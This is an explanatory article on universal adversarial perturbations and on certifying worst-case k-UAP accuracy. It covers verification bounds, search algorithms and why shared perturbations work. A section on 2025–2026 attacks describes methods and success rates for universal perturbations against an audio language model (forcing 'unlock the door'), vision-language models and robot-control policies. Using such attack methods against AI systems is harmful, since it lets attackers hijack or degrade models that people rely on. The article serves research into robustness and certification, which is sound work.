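# Universal adversarial perturbations and how to bound a network's worst-case accuracy against them

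## The question: how far can one shared perturbation lower accuracy?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small change that, added to many different inputs, makes a neural network misclassify most of them. In image recognition, it is a faint pattern of pixel noise that is hard for a person to notice. Some researchers search for such patterns. Others use formal verification to try to prove a limit on how far any single pattern below a given size can lower a particular network's accuracy.

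### Scores, margins and budgets

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before. Between layers, most networks in this field apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such function, each score would just be a weighted sum of the input values. With ReLUs, the scores are piecewise linear functions of the input, with kinks where the number entering some ReLU changes sign.

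The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. If a digit classifier scores an image of a 7 at 4.1 for "7", 3.6 for "1" and lower for every other digit, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the prediction is correct.

A perturbation δ is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the input x, and the network receives x + δ instead of x. The L-infinity norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among its entries. If this norm is capped at a budget ε, no pixel changes by more than ε, but every pixel may change by that much at once.

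### One change per input, or one for all

The usual adversarial attack computes a perturbation δ for one particular input, so the attacker has to compute a new δ for each image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes δ once and then only has to add it to each new image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such vectors exist for the image classifiers of the day. Their definition is over a distribution μ of natural images. In the notation used for verification, it requires a vector δ with

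‖δ‖ ≤ ε and P[ label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) ] ≥ r, for x drawn from μ,

where label(x) is the network's prediction and r is a target fooling rate. (The paper itself has other letters: v for the perturbation, ξ for the budget, and δ for the share of images that may escape.) For each of six networks they computed a perturbation from 10,000 training images and then added it to 50,000 images that had played no part in the computation. With a budget of 10, where the largest pixel value in an image averages about 250, the perturbations changed the prediction on 77.8% to 93.7% of them.

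In this definition, an image counts as "fooled" if δ changes the network's prediction, even if the change corrects a mistake. Later work on verification mostly compares the prediction with the true label instead, so a fooling rate of 80% does not necessarily mean an accuracy of 20%.

An attacker who can tailor δ to each input is stronger than one who must use the same δ for every input. But Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the stronger attacker is often unrealistic, since they must know exactly which input the network is about to process and be able to craft a change for it. A sticker on a camera, for example, acts on whatever the camera sees. The argument doesn't cover every attack, because someone who uploads a doctored photograph to a website does know the input. Where it does apply, testing against tailored perturbations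 underestimates how robust the network is to realistic attacks. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) lists text classification and image retrieval among the targets of universal attacks beyond ordinary image recognition.

### k-UAP accuracy

An attacker meets the 2016 definition by finding one bad δ, but a defender needs a guarantee that covers every δ within the budget. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) therefore defines worst-case robustness as the highest fooling rate that any allowed vector achieves over the distribution. Nobody can compute this rate directly because the distribution of natural images has no known closed form. Verifiers instead work on k concrete inputs x₁, …, xₖ with known labels, and a separate statistical argument extends the result to the distribution.

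Write mᵢ(xᵢ + δ) for the margin on input i after adding δ. Then

k-UAP accuracy = (1/k) · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ the number of i with mᵢ(xᵢ + δ) > 0 ].

"UAP" stands for universal adversarial perturbation. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) posed the problem in this form, and Banerjee and colleagues give an equivalent formula in terms of predicted labels. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) omits the factor 1/k, so its quantity is a count. It also treats a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as correct, while Zeng and colleagues treat it as a failure.

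The position of the minimum is what makes the problem distinctive. Suppose each input could receive its own perturbation δᵢ. The minimum would then move inside the count:

(1/k) · Σᵢ min over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ 1 if mᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ) > 0, otherwise 0 ].

This is ordinary robust accuracy, the fraction of inputs that the network classifies correctly even when the perturbation is tailored to each input. It cannot exceed the k-UAP accuracy, because choosing δ separately for each of the k inputs can cause at least as many errors as using one δ for all of them. The two are equal when a single δ causes an error on every input where some δ can.

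Researchers also ask whether a subset S of the inputs has a common perturbation, meaning a single δ within the budget that makes the network misclassify every input in S. To rule this out, a verifier must show that for every allowed δ, at least one input in S keeps a positive margin. When S contains all k inputs, such a proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 1/k. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) therefore describes the absence of a common perturbation as a relaxation of the k-UAP problem.

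Smaller subsets are more informative. If S has no common perturbation, neither does any larger set that contains S, and if a verifier finds several such subsets with no members in common, each of them contributes a survivor of its own. Knowing the answer for every subset would settle the accuracy completely:

k-UAP accuracy = 1 − (size of the largest subset with a common perturbation) / k.

A set of k inputs has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets, more than a million for k = 20, so a practical verifier can examine only a few of them.

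### An example that can be solved by hand

Take a network with one input number, two ReLUs and two classes, A and B. Let its margin in favour of A be

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 2.5) + 2·ReLU(−x − 2.5) − 0.8,

so that it predicts A when g(x) is positive. This happens for x above 2.9 and for x below −2.9, with class B in between. The three inputs are 3, −3 and 10, all truly in class A, and the budget is ε = 1. Without any perturbation the margins are 0.2, 0.2 and 14.2, and the network is right on all three.

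For the input 3, the perturbed value 3 + δ lies between 2 and 4. The second ReLU receives −5.5 − δ, which is negative for every such δ, so it outputs zero. This leaves 2·ReLU(0.5 + δ) − 0.8, which is positive exactly when δ > −0.1. The network therefore fails on this input when δ is −0.1 or lower.

By symmetry, the margin at −3 is 2·ReLU(0.5 − δ) − 0.8, and the network fails there when δ is 0.1 or higher. At 10, only the first ReLU is active, so the margin is 14.2 + 2δ, which never drops below 12.2.

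| δ | margin at 3 | margin at −3 | margin at 10 | still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 2 of 3 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 14.0 | 2 of 3 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 15.2 | 2 of 3 |

No δ is both at most −0.1 and at least 0.1, so no single δ makes the network misclassify both 3 and −3. At least two of the three inputs are always classified correctly, and δ = −0.5 leaves exactly two correct, so the k-UAP accuracy is 2/3.

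No single perturbation δ makes the network misclassify both 3 and −3, because the larger of their two margins is 2·(0.5 + |δ|) − 0.8, which is at least 0.2 for every δ. At least one of the two therefore stays correctly classified, and so does the input 10, so accuracy on the three inputs is at least 2/3. Showing only that no single perturbation makes the network misclassify all three would have proved a lower bound of 1/3.

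An attacker who could choose a separate δ for each input would use −0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on −3, which would lower the accuracy to 1/3, half the worst-case accuracy under a shared δ. Banerjee and Singh make the general point that if two inputs each have an adversarial perturbation but no single perturbation works on both, a verifier that treats the inputs separately can never prove that no shared one exists, however powerful it is.

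### Closing in from both sides

For a real network nobody can read the answer off a table. What researchers can do is trap it between bounds:

individually certified accuracy ≤ best certified k-UAP accuracy ≤ true k-UAP accuracy ≤ accuracy under any δ that an attack finds.

The rightmost inequality holds because the true value is a minimum over all allowed δ, and an attack evaluates only one of them. In the example, an attack that returns δ = −0.5 gives 2/3, which is the true value, while a weaker attack that returns δ = 0.05 gives 3/3. Neither result rules out a perturbation that lowers accuracy further. Choosing δ = 0 also counts as an attack, so the k-UAP accuracy never exceeds the network's ordinary accuracy on the same inputs.

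A certified k-UAP accuracy is a proven lower bound on the true value. The left end of the chain is the fraction of inputs that an individual verifier, which treats each input alone, can prove safe from every δ. An input that is safe from every δ is also safe from the shared one, so this fraction is already a valid certificate for the universal problem. The word "best" in the chain matters because a particular relational verifier, which uses the fact that all inputs share δ, may rely on cruder estimates of the network than a particular individual verifier and so certify a lower accuracy. Both results are valid lower bounds on the same number, so one can keep the larger.

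Requiring the perturbation to be shared gives better bounds on real networks. On 100 random images of handwritten digits with ε = 6/255, Zeng and colleagues certified 69.0% accuracy for one convolutional network by treating the images individually and 78.7% by requiring a shared perturbation, both averaged over three runs. The true k-UAP accuracy in each run is at least as high as the better certified value, but the certificate alone doesn't show how much higher it is. If an attack lowers the accuracy to the certified value, that value is the exact k-UAP accuracy. Otherwise, the gap between the certified value and the accuracy under attack may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both.

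### Why exact answers are hard

Zeng and colleagues note that computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard even for one input and a small ReLU network, a result they credit to Guy Katz and colleagues. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would also solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found and fixed flaws in the early proofs for neural networks and confirmed the claim. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), showed that the problem remains hard when ReLU is the only activation function.

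Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for a single hidden layer and a single output, on any region of inputs that contains a small ball. Every L-infinity box with ε > 0 is such a region. Their construction also shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, and give each line a positive or negative weight. Build a network with one input xᵢ per point, and for each line between points i and j add the term

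wᵢⱼ · ( ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) ), which equals wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If the inputs are 1 for one group of points and 0 for the rest, the output is the total weight of the lines between the two groups. Froese and colleagues proved that the output can be positive for some input if and only if some division of the points has a positive total weight, and that deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete. A smaller budget does not make this construction any easier to decide, because halving every input halves the output without changing its sign.

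These are worst cases built for the purpose. In practice, when the budget is small, the inputs to many ReLUs cannot change sign, and those ReLUs do not add to the difficulty. The running example has three executions (an execution is one run of the network on one perturbed input) with two ReLUs each. Only two of these six ReLUs have inputs that can change sign when ε = 1: the first ReLU for the input 3 and the second for −3. The example is also easier because it has only one input coordinate. For one hidden layer with m ReLUs and d input coordinates, Froese and colleagues bound the number of directions that need checking in a closely related problem by 2mᵈ⁻¹. This bound is 2 when d = 1, but it is too large to be useful for an image with 784 pixels.

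Sharing δ does not make the exact problem easier. One can write it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. But Banerjee and Singh point out that a network with n ReLUs and k executions may need on the order of n × k integer variables. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with that number.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true statement in the class it handles. Suresh and colleagues describe the fast verifiers as sound but incomplete, so a property may still hold when one of them fails to prove it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) says these verifiers gain speed by accepting looser bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise presents a choice between approximate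 bounds and complete verification, which requires more computation.

A verifier is complete only relative to a class of questions. In the running example, a complete individual verifier would prove that the input 10 is safe, find perturbations that fool 3 and −3, and stop with a certified accuracy of 1/3. Each of these results is correct, but accuracy under one shared perturbation never falls below 2/3, because no single perturbation fools both 3 and −3. The verifier cannot establish this because it checks each input separately.

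### What to fix before comparing numbers

A k-UAP accuracy means little without the budget, and budgets are given in different units. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a budget of 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Banerjee and Singh use budgets of 0.08 to 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale for handwritten digits, but only 1/255 to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

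The k-UAP accuracy depends on k, the number of inputs that share the perturbation. When k = 1, its average over inputs is ordinary robust accuracy. For randomly chosen inputs, the expected value never falls as k grows, because one δ has to cause errors on more inputs at once. In the running example, the average is 1/3 over the three single inputs, 1/2 over the three pairs, and 2/3 for the full set. Banerjee and Singh use 20 random digits or 10 random photographs and average over ten repetitions, while Zeng and colleagues use 100 inputs and average over three, so their percentages are not directly comparable, even for the same network and budget.

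Accuracy under perturbation can be computed with or without the inputs that the network already misclassifies, and either convention is defensible. Suppose the network misclassifies 2 of 20 inputs from the start, and the worst δ fools 3 more while leaving those 2 wrong. Counting all 20 gives an accuracy of 15/20, or 75%. Leaving out the 2 gives 15/18, or 83%, which is the fraction of initially correct predictions that stay correct.

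Finally, adding δ can push a pixel outside its valid range, for instance by making a black pixel darker than black. An attack on real images would normally clip such values back into range, but the formulation of Zeng and colleagues has no clipping step. After clipping, a black pixel stays as it was while a grey one in another image still darkens, so the two images no longer receive the same change. A certificate for an unclipped shared δ therefore does not automatically cover the clipped attack, though an individual certificate still covers it, because clipping never moves a valid image's pixels further from their original values.

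## Searching for a damaging perturbation: the upper bound on accuracy

The accuracy under any δ within the budget is an upper bound on the k-UAP accuracy. Computing it takes only k runs of the network and a count of the correct predictions, so the search comes before the proof. If some δ leaves 12 of 20 inputs correctly classified, no sound verifier can certify more than 60% accuracy on those inputs, and a verifier that has reached 50% can gain at most two more. Sometimes the search alone is enough, because it finds a δ that pushes accuracy below what the application requires.

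### Pushing one image at a time

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts from δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images in order. For each image xᵢ it does the following:

1. Add the current δ to the image. If the network's prediction has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, measured by Euclidean length, that changes the prediction on xᵢ + δ.
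3. Replace δ with δ + r and project it back into the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this means lowering every entry above ε to ε and raising every entry below −ε to −ε.

After each full pass, the algorithm computes the fraction of images on which the perturbation fools the network. It stops if that fraction has reached the target, and otherwise makes another pass.

Finding the smallest push is itself a hard problem, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate it with an earlier method of theirs called DeepFool. This method treats the network as linear near the current point. If the margin m were exactly linear with gradient ∇m, the shortest push to the point where it reaches zero would be

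r = −m · ∇m / ‖∇m‖².

DeepFool takes that step, computes a new linear approximation and repeats until the prediction changes.

A push that fools the network on one image can undo the effect of an earlier push on another. In the running example, where the budget is ε = 1, this happens on every pass. Starting from δ = 0, the input 3 needs a push of −0.1 (a tie counts as an error). The input −3 then needs a push of +0.2, which takes δ to 0.1, so the network classifies 3 correctly again. The input 10 needs a push of −7.2 to reach 2.9, which would take δ to −7.1, but the projection limits δ to −1. At the end of the pass, the network is wrong only on 3, and its accuracy is 2/3. The second pass skips 3, moves δ to 0.1 to fool the network on −3, and then returns it to −1 when trying to fool the network on 10. Every later pass does the same. The accuracy of 2/3 happens to be the exact answer, but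 if the target fooling rate is above 1/3, the algorithm never stops. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

The search worked well enough to establish that universal adversarial perturbations exist. The original experiment tested six standard classifiers of the time for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CaffeNet and VGG-F had fooling rates above 93% on unseen images, and ResNet-152 came next with 84.0%. Even 500 training images, fewer than one per class, were enough to find a δ that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images, compared with 78.9% when the search used 10,000.

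The perturbations also fooled networks that were not used to compute them. The table gives the fooling rates for four of the six networks.

| δ computed on | tested on VGG-F | tested on GoogLeNet | tested on VGG-19 | tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 53.6% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

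An attacker without access to the target network can therefore compute δ on their own network, usually called a surrogate, and expect it to do some damage to the target. The same δ can also be used to compute an upper bound on the target's accuracy, since the count is valid however δ was found. This bound will usually be looser than one from a direct search on the target.

### Climbing the average loss

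Shafahi and colleagues dropped the image-by-image pushes and wrote the search as a single optimisation problem:

maximise (1/N) · Σᵢ min{ ℓ(xᵢ + δ), β } subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and β is a cap. Each step takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of their average capped loss with respect to δ, moves δ in the direction that increases this loss, and projects δ back into the budget. The search uses the loss instead of the number of errors because a tiny change in δ usually changes no predictions, so the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere.

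Without the cap, the average loss can be a poor stand-in for the number of errors, because the cross-entropy of a single image has no upper limit. Suppose there are ten images and ten classes. One δ produces a loss of 100 on one image and 0.1 on each of the others, for an average of about 10.1 and one error. Another δ produces a loss of 3 on every image. The correct class then has a probability of about 5%, so some other class must have a higher one, and all ten predictions are wrong. Maximising the average loss would still select the first δ. With a cap of 9, the averages become 0.99 and 3, so maximising would select the second. An image whose loss is above the cap also stops contributing to the gradient, so later steps focus on the images that the network still classifies correctly. Shafahi and colleagues found that a cap of 9 made the attack on one ImageNet network, Inception-V3, more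 damaging than no cap.

They also compared the two methods on the same 5,000 training images, with ten passes each and a budget of 10. Inception-V1 classifies 69.7% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 40.7% under the older algorithm's perturbation and to 19.8% under the one from gradient ascent. Gradient ascent took 482 seconds and the older algorithm took 9,856. On VGG-16, accuracy was 36.0% with the older algorithm and 22.5% with gradient ascent. So anyone who had only the older attack would have overestimated Inception-V1's worst-case accuracy on the validation images by at least 20 percentage points.

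*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes other ways to search. Some attacks train a second network to turn random numbers into perturbations, so each draw gives a new candidate. Others use no images and instead disturb the values inside the target network's layers. These image-free attacks suit an attacker who has no data, but they offer little for the k-UAP problem, because whoever computes the bound already has the k inputs.

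### Attacks on the models of 2025 and 2026

Most recent universal attacks still rely on projected gradient steps and differ from earlier ones mainly in their targets. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. They searched for one waveform δ, with no sample above 0.02 in absolute value, that makes the model's audio encoder represent any recording as if it were a chosen spoken command. They computed one δ per command and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three held-out sets. When the target was "unlock the door", the model transcribed an average of 92.6% of the recordings as exactly that phrase. The average was 72.8% when the target was the model's wake phrase. Random noise of the same size never produced any of the commands.

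Speech attacks that must also work on unknown systems tend to be louder. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation using Whisper, an open speech recogniser. They counted an attack as successful when at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong. The perturbation succeeded on 100% of the test recordings with Whisper, about 84% with Tencent's and Alibaba's commercial services, and 60% with iFlytek's. But the signal-to-noise ratio was −6.96 decibels, so the perturbation carried about five times the power of the speech. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes it as a general weakness of universal audio attacks that a perturbation large enough to work on many recordings adds plainly audible noise.

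In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) used a pixel budget of 12/255 to attack models that handle both pictures and text. Their full attack also replaces one word in each caption. They computed the image perturbation on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On the task of finding the right caption for a picture, the image perturbation alone had an attack success rate of 80.5% on that model, but only 20.3% on ALBEF, a matcher with a different training objective. A high success rate on the model used to compute a perturbation is therefore weak evidence that it will work on other models.

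Success rates also depend on how success is defined. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, note that papers on universal attacks against such models often report success rates of 60% to 80%. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers, with and without the attack, from four open models. The attack disturbed 66.4% of the answers, but any of the text the attacker wanted to plant appeared in only 0.756%, and it appeared word for word in only two cases. For worst-case accuracy, a disturbed answer only has to be wrong. An attacker who wants to steer the model must get it to produce the intended content, which Ziv and colleagues did in speech.

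### Patches, objects and changing light

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested shared patterns in robot control by placing a patterned square, 25 centimetres on a side, under objects that a simulated robot had to handle. FastWAM, the control model used to optimise the patches, completed 95.5% of its tasks without a patch, 62.25% with a random patch and 32.5% with the best optimised one, so the random pattern accounts for more than half of the drop. On a second model, LaWAM, a random patch lowered success only from 99% to 92.25%, while a patch optimised on FastWAM lowered it to 41.75%. This is better evidence that the optimisation matters.

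Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, tested a textured sphere with a 3-centimetre radius on a real two-armed robot. Average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% when the model RDT controlled the robot, and from 60.2% to 28.4% when Pi0 did. They had no access to gradients, so at each step of the search they changed all the texture's pixels by small random amounts, measured the effect of that change and of its exact opposite, and moved the texture toward the more damaging one. During the search they also rotated the texture at random, rescaled it by up to 20% and varied its contrast and brightness. Their baseline scene had no sphere, so given what the random patch did to FastWAM, some of the loss may come from having any strange object on the table.

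The patch and the sphere replace pixels with no ε limit on the change, and their positions in the image depend on the camera, so neither is a valid δ in the k-UAP problem. Their success rates therefore don't bound k-UAP accuracy, but they show that a pattern computed in advance can remain effective despite printing, the camera lens and the movement of an arm.

An ordinary additive perturbation is much more fragile, as Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, showed on ImageNet. They applied random transformations to δ itself before adding it to the images, and asked how often the transformed δ still fooled at least 60% of them. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, an ordinary universal perturbation never did. With shifts of up to two pixels it did so 35.9% of the time, and with mild changes of scale, angle, contrast and brightness together, 22.3%. They then averaged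 the loss over sampled transformations as well as over images during the search, and these figures rose to 93.2%, 97.1% and 96.1%. Each figure rests on 738 random transformations. That number comes from a standard sampling bound,

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²),

which for ψ = φ = 0.05 means that the observed share is within 5 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability.

Xu and Singh could not print a transparent sticker for a camera, so for their only physical test they transmitted a perturbation over the air to a base station that uses a neural network to predict the state of a radio channel. The ordinary universal perturbation reduced the quality of the predictions by 1.91 decibels, hardly more than the 1.84 decibels from random noise. The perturbation designed to withstand transformations reduced it by 4.06 decibels.

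A certificate already covers a rotated or dimmed δ, provided that the transformed vector stays within the budget and all k inputs receive the same version. This is because k-UAP accuracy is defined as a minimum over all vectors within the budget. Fragility affects how likely an attacker is to achieve the worst case in practice.

### Is the shared perturbation the more realistic threat?

Banerjee and colleagues call the tailored attack unrealistic because the attacker must know each input in advance. Xu and Singh add that such an attacker must also compute the perturbation in real time and combine it with the input exactly. (As Xu and Singh's own experiments show, the ordinary universal perturbation still needs the exact combination.)

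The computation needed to attack each recording separately is a weaker obstacle than not knowing the input in advance. Sun and colleagues write that per-recording attacks require too much computation for real-time use, and *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) calls them impractical at large scale. But Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, list attacks that compute the whole perturbation in a single step, and hardware keeps getting faster. Faster computation still doesn't let an attacker who wants to disturb live speech fit a perturbation to words that nobody has spoken yet.

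But many attackers know the input. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the data entering the network, from physical ones, and note that most published attacks are digital. That access is realistic for someone who writes a spam message, uploads a recording to a voice check or has broken into the connection between a camera and a server. Such an attacker may not need the network's weights, because query-based attacks fit a perturbation to one input by trying variants and watching the output. Against these attackers, a bound on k-UAP accuracy is too optimistic, and the individually certified accuracy is the figure to use.

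Some attackers fall between these cases. One who can see roughly what the camera sees could store several perturbations and switch between them. In the running example, an attacker who stores −0.5 and 0.5, both well inside the budget, and can tell positive inputs from negative ones can lower accuracy to 1/3, the same as with full tailoring. Such a collection is easy to build. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained clearly different perturbations for the same network just by shuffling the training images. An attacker can also reuse the patch of Liu and colleagues without new computation, because moving it under a different object changes which object the robot fails to handle.

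Inputs can also receive different perturbations even when the attacker doesn't tailor them. For example, a sound that plays on a loop in a room overlaps each spoken command at a different point, so each recording receives a shifted version of δ. A certificate that assumes the same vector is added to every input doesn't cover these shifts.

The realism argument therefore holds for an attacker who must fix the pattern before the inputs exist and cannot change it afterwards, such as someone who puts a sticker on a lens. It applies poorly to systems whose users supply the inputs.

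### How a search fails, and how that shows

When a search finds no perturbation that lowers accuracy much, either the network is robust or the search was poor. In an extreme case, Liu and Lao's perturbations had no detectable effect on BLIP-2, one of the four models, in any of 2,205 answer pairs at a budget of 16/255, even when they used BLIP-2 itself as a surrogate in the search. BLIP-2 may be robust to such perturbations, but a failed attack cannot establish that.

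The choice of gradient step alone can greatly change the measured accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, Shafahi and colleagues used four variants of gradient ascent to attack one network that was 95.2% accurate on clean images. Plain gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.56%. The other three variants, which use momentum or rescale the gradient, reduced it to between 13.08% and 13.79%. Without those three runs, 42.56% might have been mistaken for the network's worst-case accuracy. Close agreement between methods is reassuring, though they could all have missed the same more damaging δ.

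A search can also stop at a δ that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of earlier universal attacks to such local optima, and try to avoid them by computing gradients a few steps ahead. Removing this look-ahead reduced their full attack's success rate on one unseen version of CLIP from 61.8% to 39.3%. A simpler remedy is to run the search many times from random starting points and keep the lowest accuracy. If the accuracies vary widely between runs, more runs are likely to find a lower one.

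Another mistake is to tune δ on the wrong inputs. An attacker optimises a perturbation over a large training set because it has to work on unseen images. The k-UAP accuracy concerns k particular inputs, so optimising on exactly those gives a tighter bound. For the inputs 3 and 10 from the running example, a δ of 0.5, tuned on data clustered around −3, leaves both predictions correct, while a δ of −0.5 makes one of them wrong. The mismatch is worse when the training data come from a different dataset. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that universal perturbations transfer less well between datasets than between models.

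Some signs of a bad search are easy to check. Every δ within a small budget is also within a larger one, so if the measured accuracy rises as the budget grows, the search at the larger budget has failed. A direct search has also failed if it lowers accuracy less than random noise or a perturbation taken from another network does.

Gradients can also vanish, as the running example shows. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). At δ = 0 the gradients from the inputs 3 and −3 cancel exactly, so only the input 10 can move δ. Its margin is 14.2, so its loss is less than a millionth, and the gradient of the average loss is about 0.0000005. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient ascent needs nearly 200 steps to bring δ down to −0.1, where the first error appears. If the search stops after 100 steps, the measured accuracy is 3/3. If each step instead has a fixed length of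 0.1 and uses only the sign of the gradient, the first error appears after one step. The search then settles around δ = −0.5, halfway to the edge of the budget. Below −0.5 the first ReLU outputs zero for the input 3, so the loss on that input stops rising, and the gradient from the input −3 moves δ back up. At δ = −0.5 the network is wrong on 3 and right on −3 and 10, so its accuracy is 2/3, the exact minimum already calculated by hand.

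## Why one perturbation can fool many inputs

A search can find a single perturbation δ that fools a network on most of 50,000 photographs not used in the search. The photographs have little in common, so the explanation must lie mostly in the network.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Near input i, treat the margin as a linear function of δ:

mᵢ(xᵢ + δ) ≈ aᵢ + wᵢ·δ.

Here aᵢ is the margin without a perturbation, and each weight in the vector wᵢ is the change in the margin per unit change in one pixel. The best δ for fooling this one input within an L-infinity budget of ε lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

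A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 0.03. Changing one pixel value by ε moves the margin by only 0.0003, but changing them all, each in the direction that lowers the margin, lowers it by 0.92. If the signs in δ are random, most of these contributions cancel and the margin typically moves by about 0.017. The first effect is √3,072, or about 55, times as large as the second, and this ratio grows with the number of pixel values.

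Now we apply the same δ to two inputs. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each input two pixels and a margin of 1, and set w₁ = (2, 2).

| w₂ | relation to w₁ | smallest ε at which one δ fools both | that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | same direction | 0.25 | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| (2, −2) | at right angles | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) |
| (−2, −2) | opposite | none | none |

In the last row, the two margins add up to 2 for every δ, so at least one is always 1 or more.

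A single δ can still lower the margins of many inputs when their wᵢ are unrelated, but its effect on each input shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If the weights of k inputs have random signs, the natural choice is to give each pixel of δ the sign opposite to the majority of the weights at that pixel. This lowers each margin by roughly 0.8/√k times as much as a perturbation tailored to that input. With 100 inputs and the CIFAR-10 numbers above, the reduction is about 0.07, still four times the effect of random noise. With 10,000 inputs it is about 0.007, well below the effect of noise. A small δ that fools most of a large dataset is therefore a sign that the wᵢ are related.

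The number of classes also limits how many inputs one perturbation δ can fool in a linear classifier. Any δ raises the score of some class t at least as much as it raises every other score, so it cannot fool correctly classified inputs from class t. If the L classes are equally common, δ can fool at most a fraction 1 − 1/L of the correctly classified inputs, which is 50% for two classes and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

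### The normals to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. The shortest perturbation r that takes an image to the boundary points along the boundary's normal at the point where it reaches it. In the linear case, r points along −wᵢ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this property in their original paper to test whether the harmful directions of different images are related.

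"Universal adversarial perturbations" computes r, the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, for many ImageNet validation images on CaffeNet. Each r is approximately normal to the decision boundary near its image. The paper scales these normals to length 1 and uses them as the columns of a matrix N. The singular values of N measure how strongly the columns extend along a series of perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. These values fall much faster for the normals than for random columns, so a small number of directions accounts for much of the normals' extent.

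If that is why universal perturbations exist, even a random vector from the leading directions should fool the network on more images than ordinary noise does. The researchers drew one from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and tested it on images they had not used to compute N. All the perturbations in this comparison have a Euclidean length of 2,000, while an average image has a length of about 50,000.

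| perturbation of length 2,000 | images fooled |
|---|---|
| random vector | 10% |
| random vector from the leading 100-dimensional subspace | nearly 38% |
| optimised universal perturbation | 85% |

A random vector needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of that length lies along the normal to the decision boundary. With about 150,000 pixel values, √d is nearly 400, so the shortest perturbation tailored to the image has a length of about 50. The universal perturbation has a length of about 2,000, which is some 40 times the length of the tailored perturbation and a tenth of the length of the random vector.

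The singular values in the experiment show that the harmful directions lie in a common subspace, but not whether they agree in sign, because negating a column of N leaves the singular values unchanged. For example, a linear classifier with two classes has normals along a single line, so N has rank 1, the most extreme correlation possible. Yet if the classes are balanced, one δ can fool only half of the inputs. Similarly, the running example has one input coordinate, so every normal is 1 or −1, but no single δ fools both 3 and −3.

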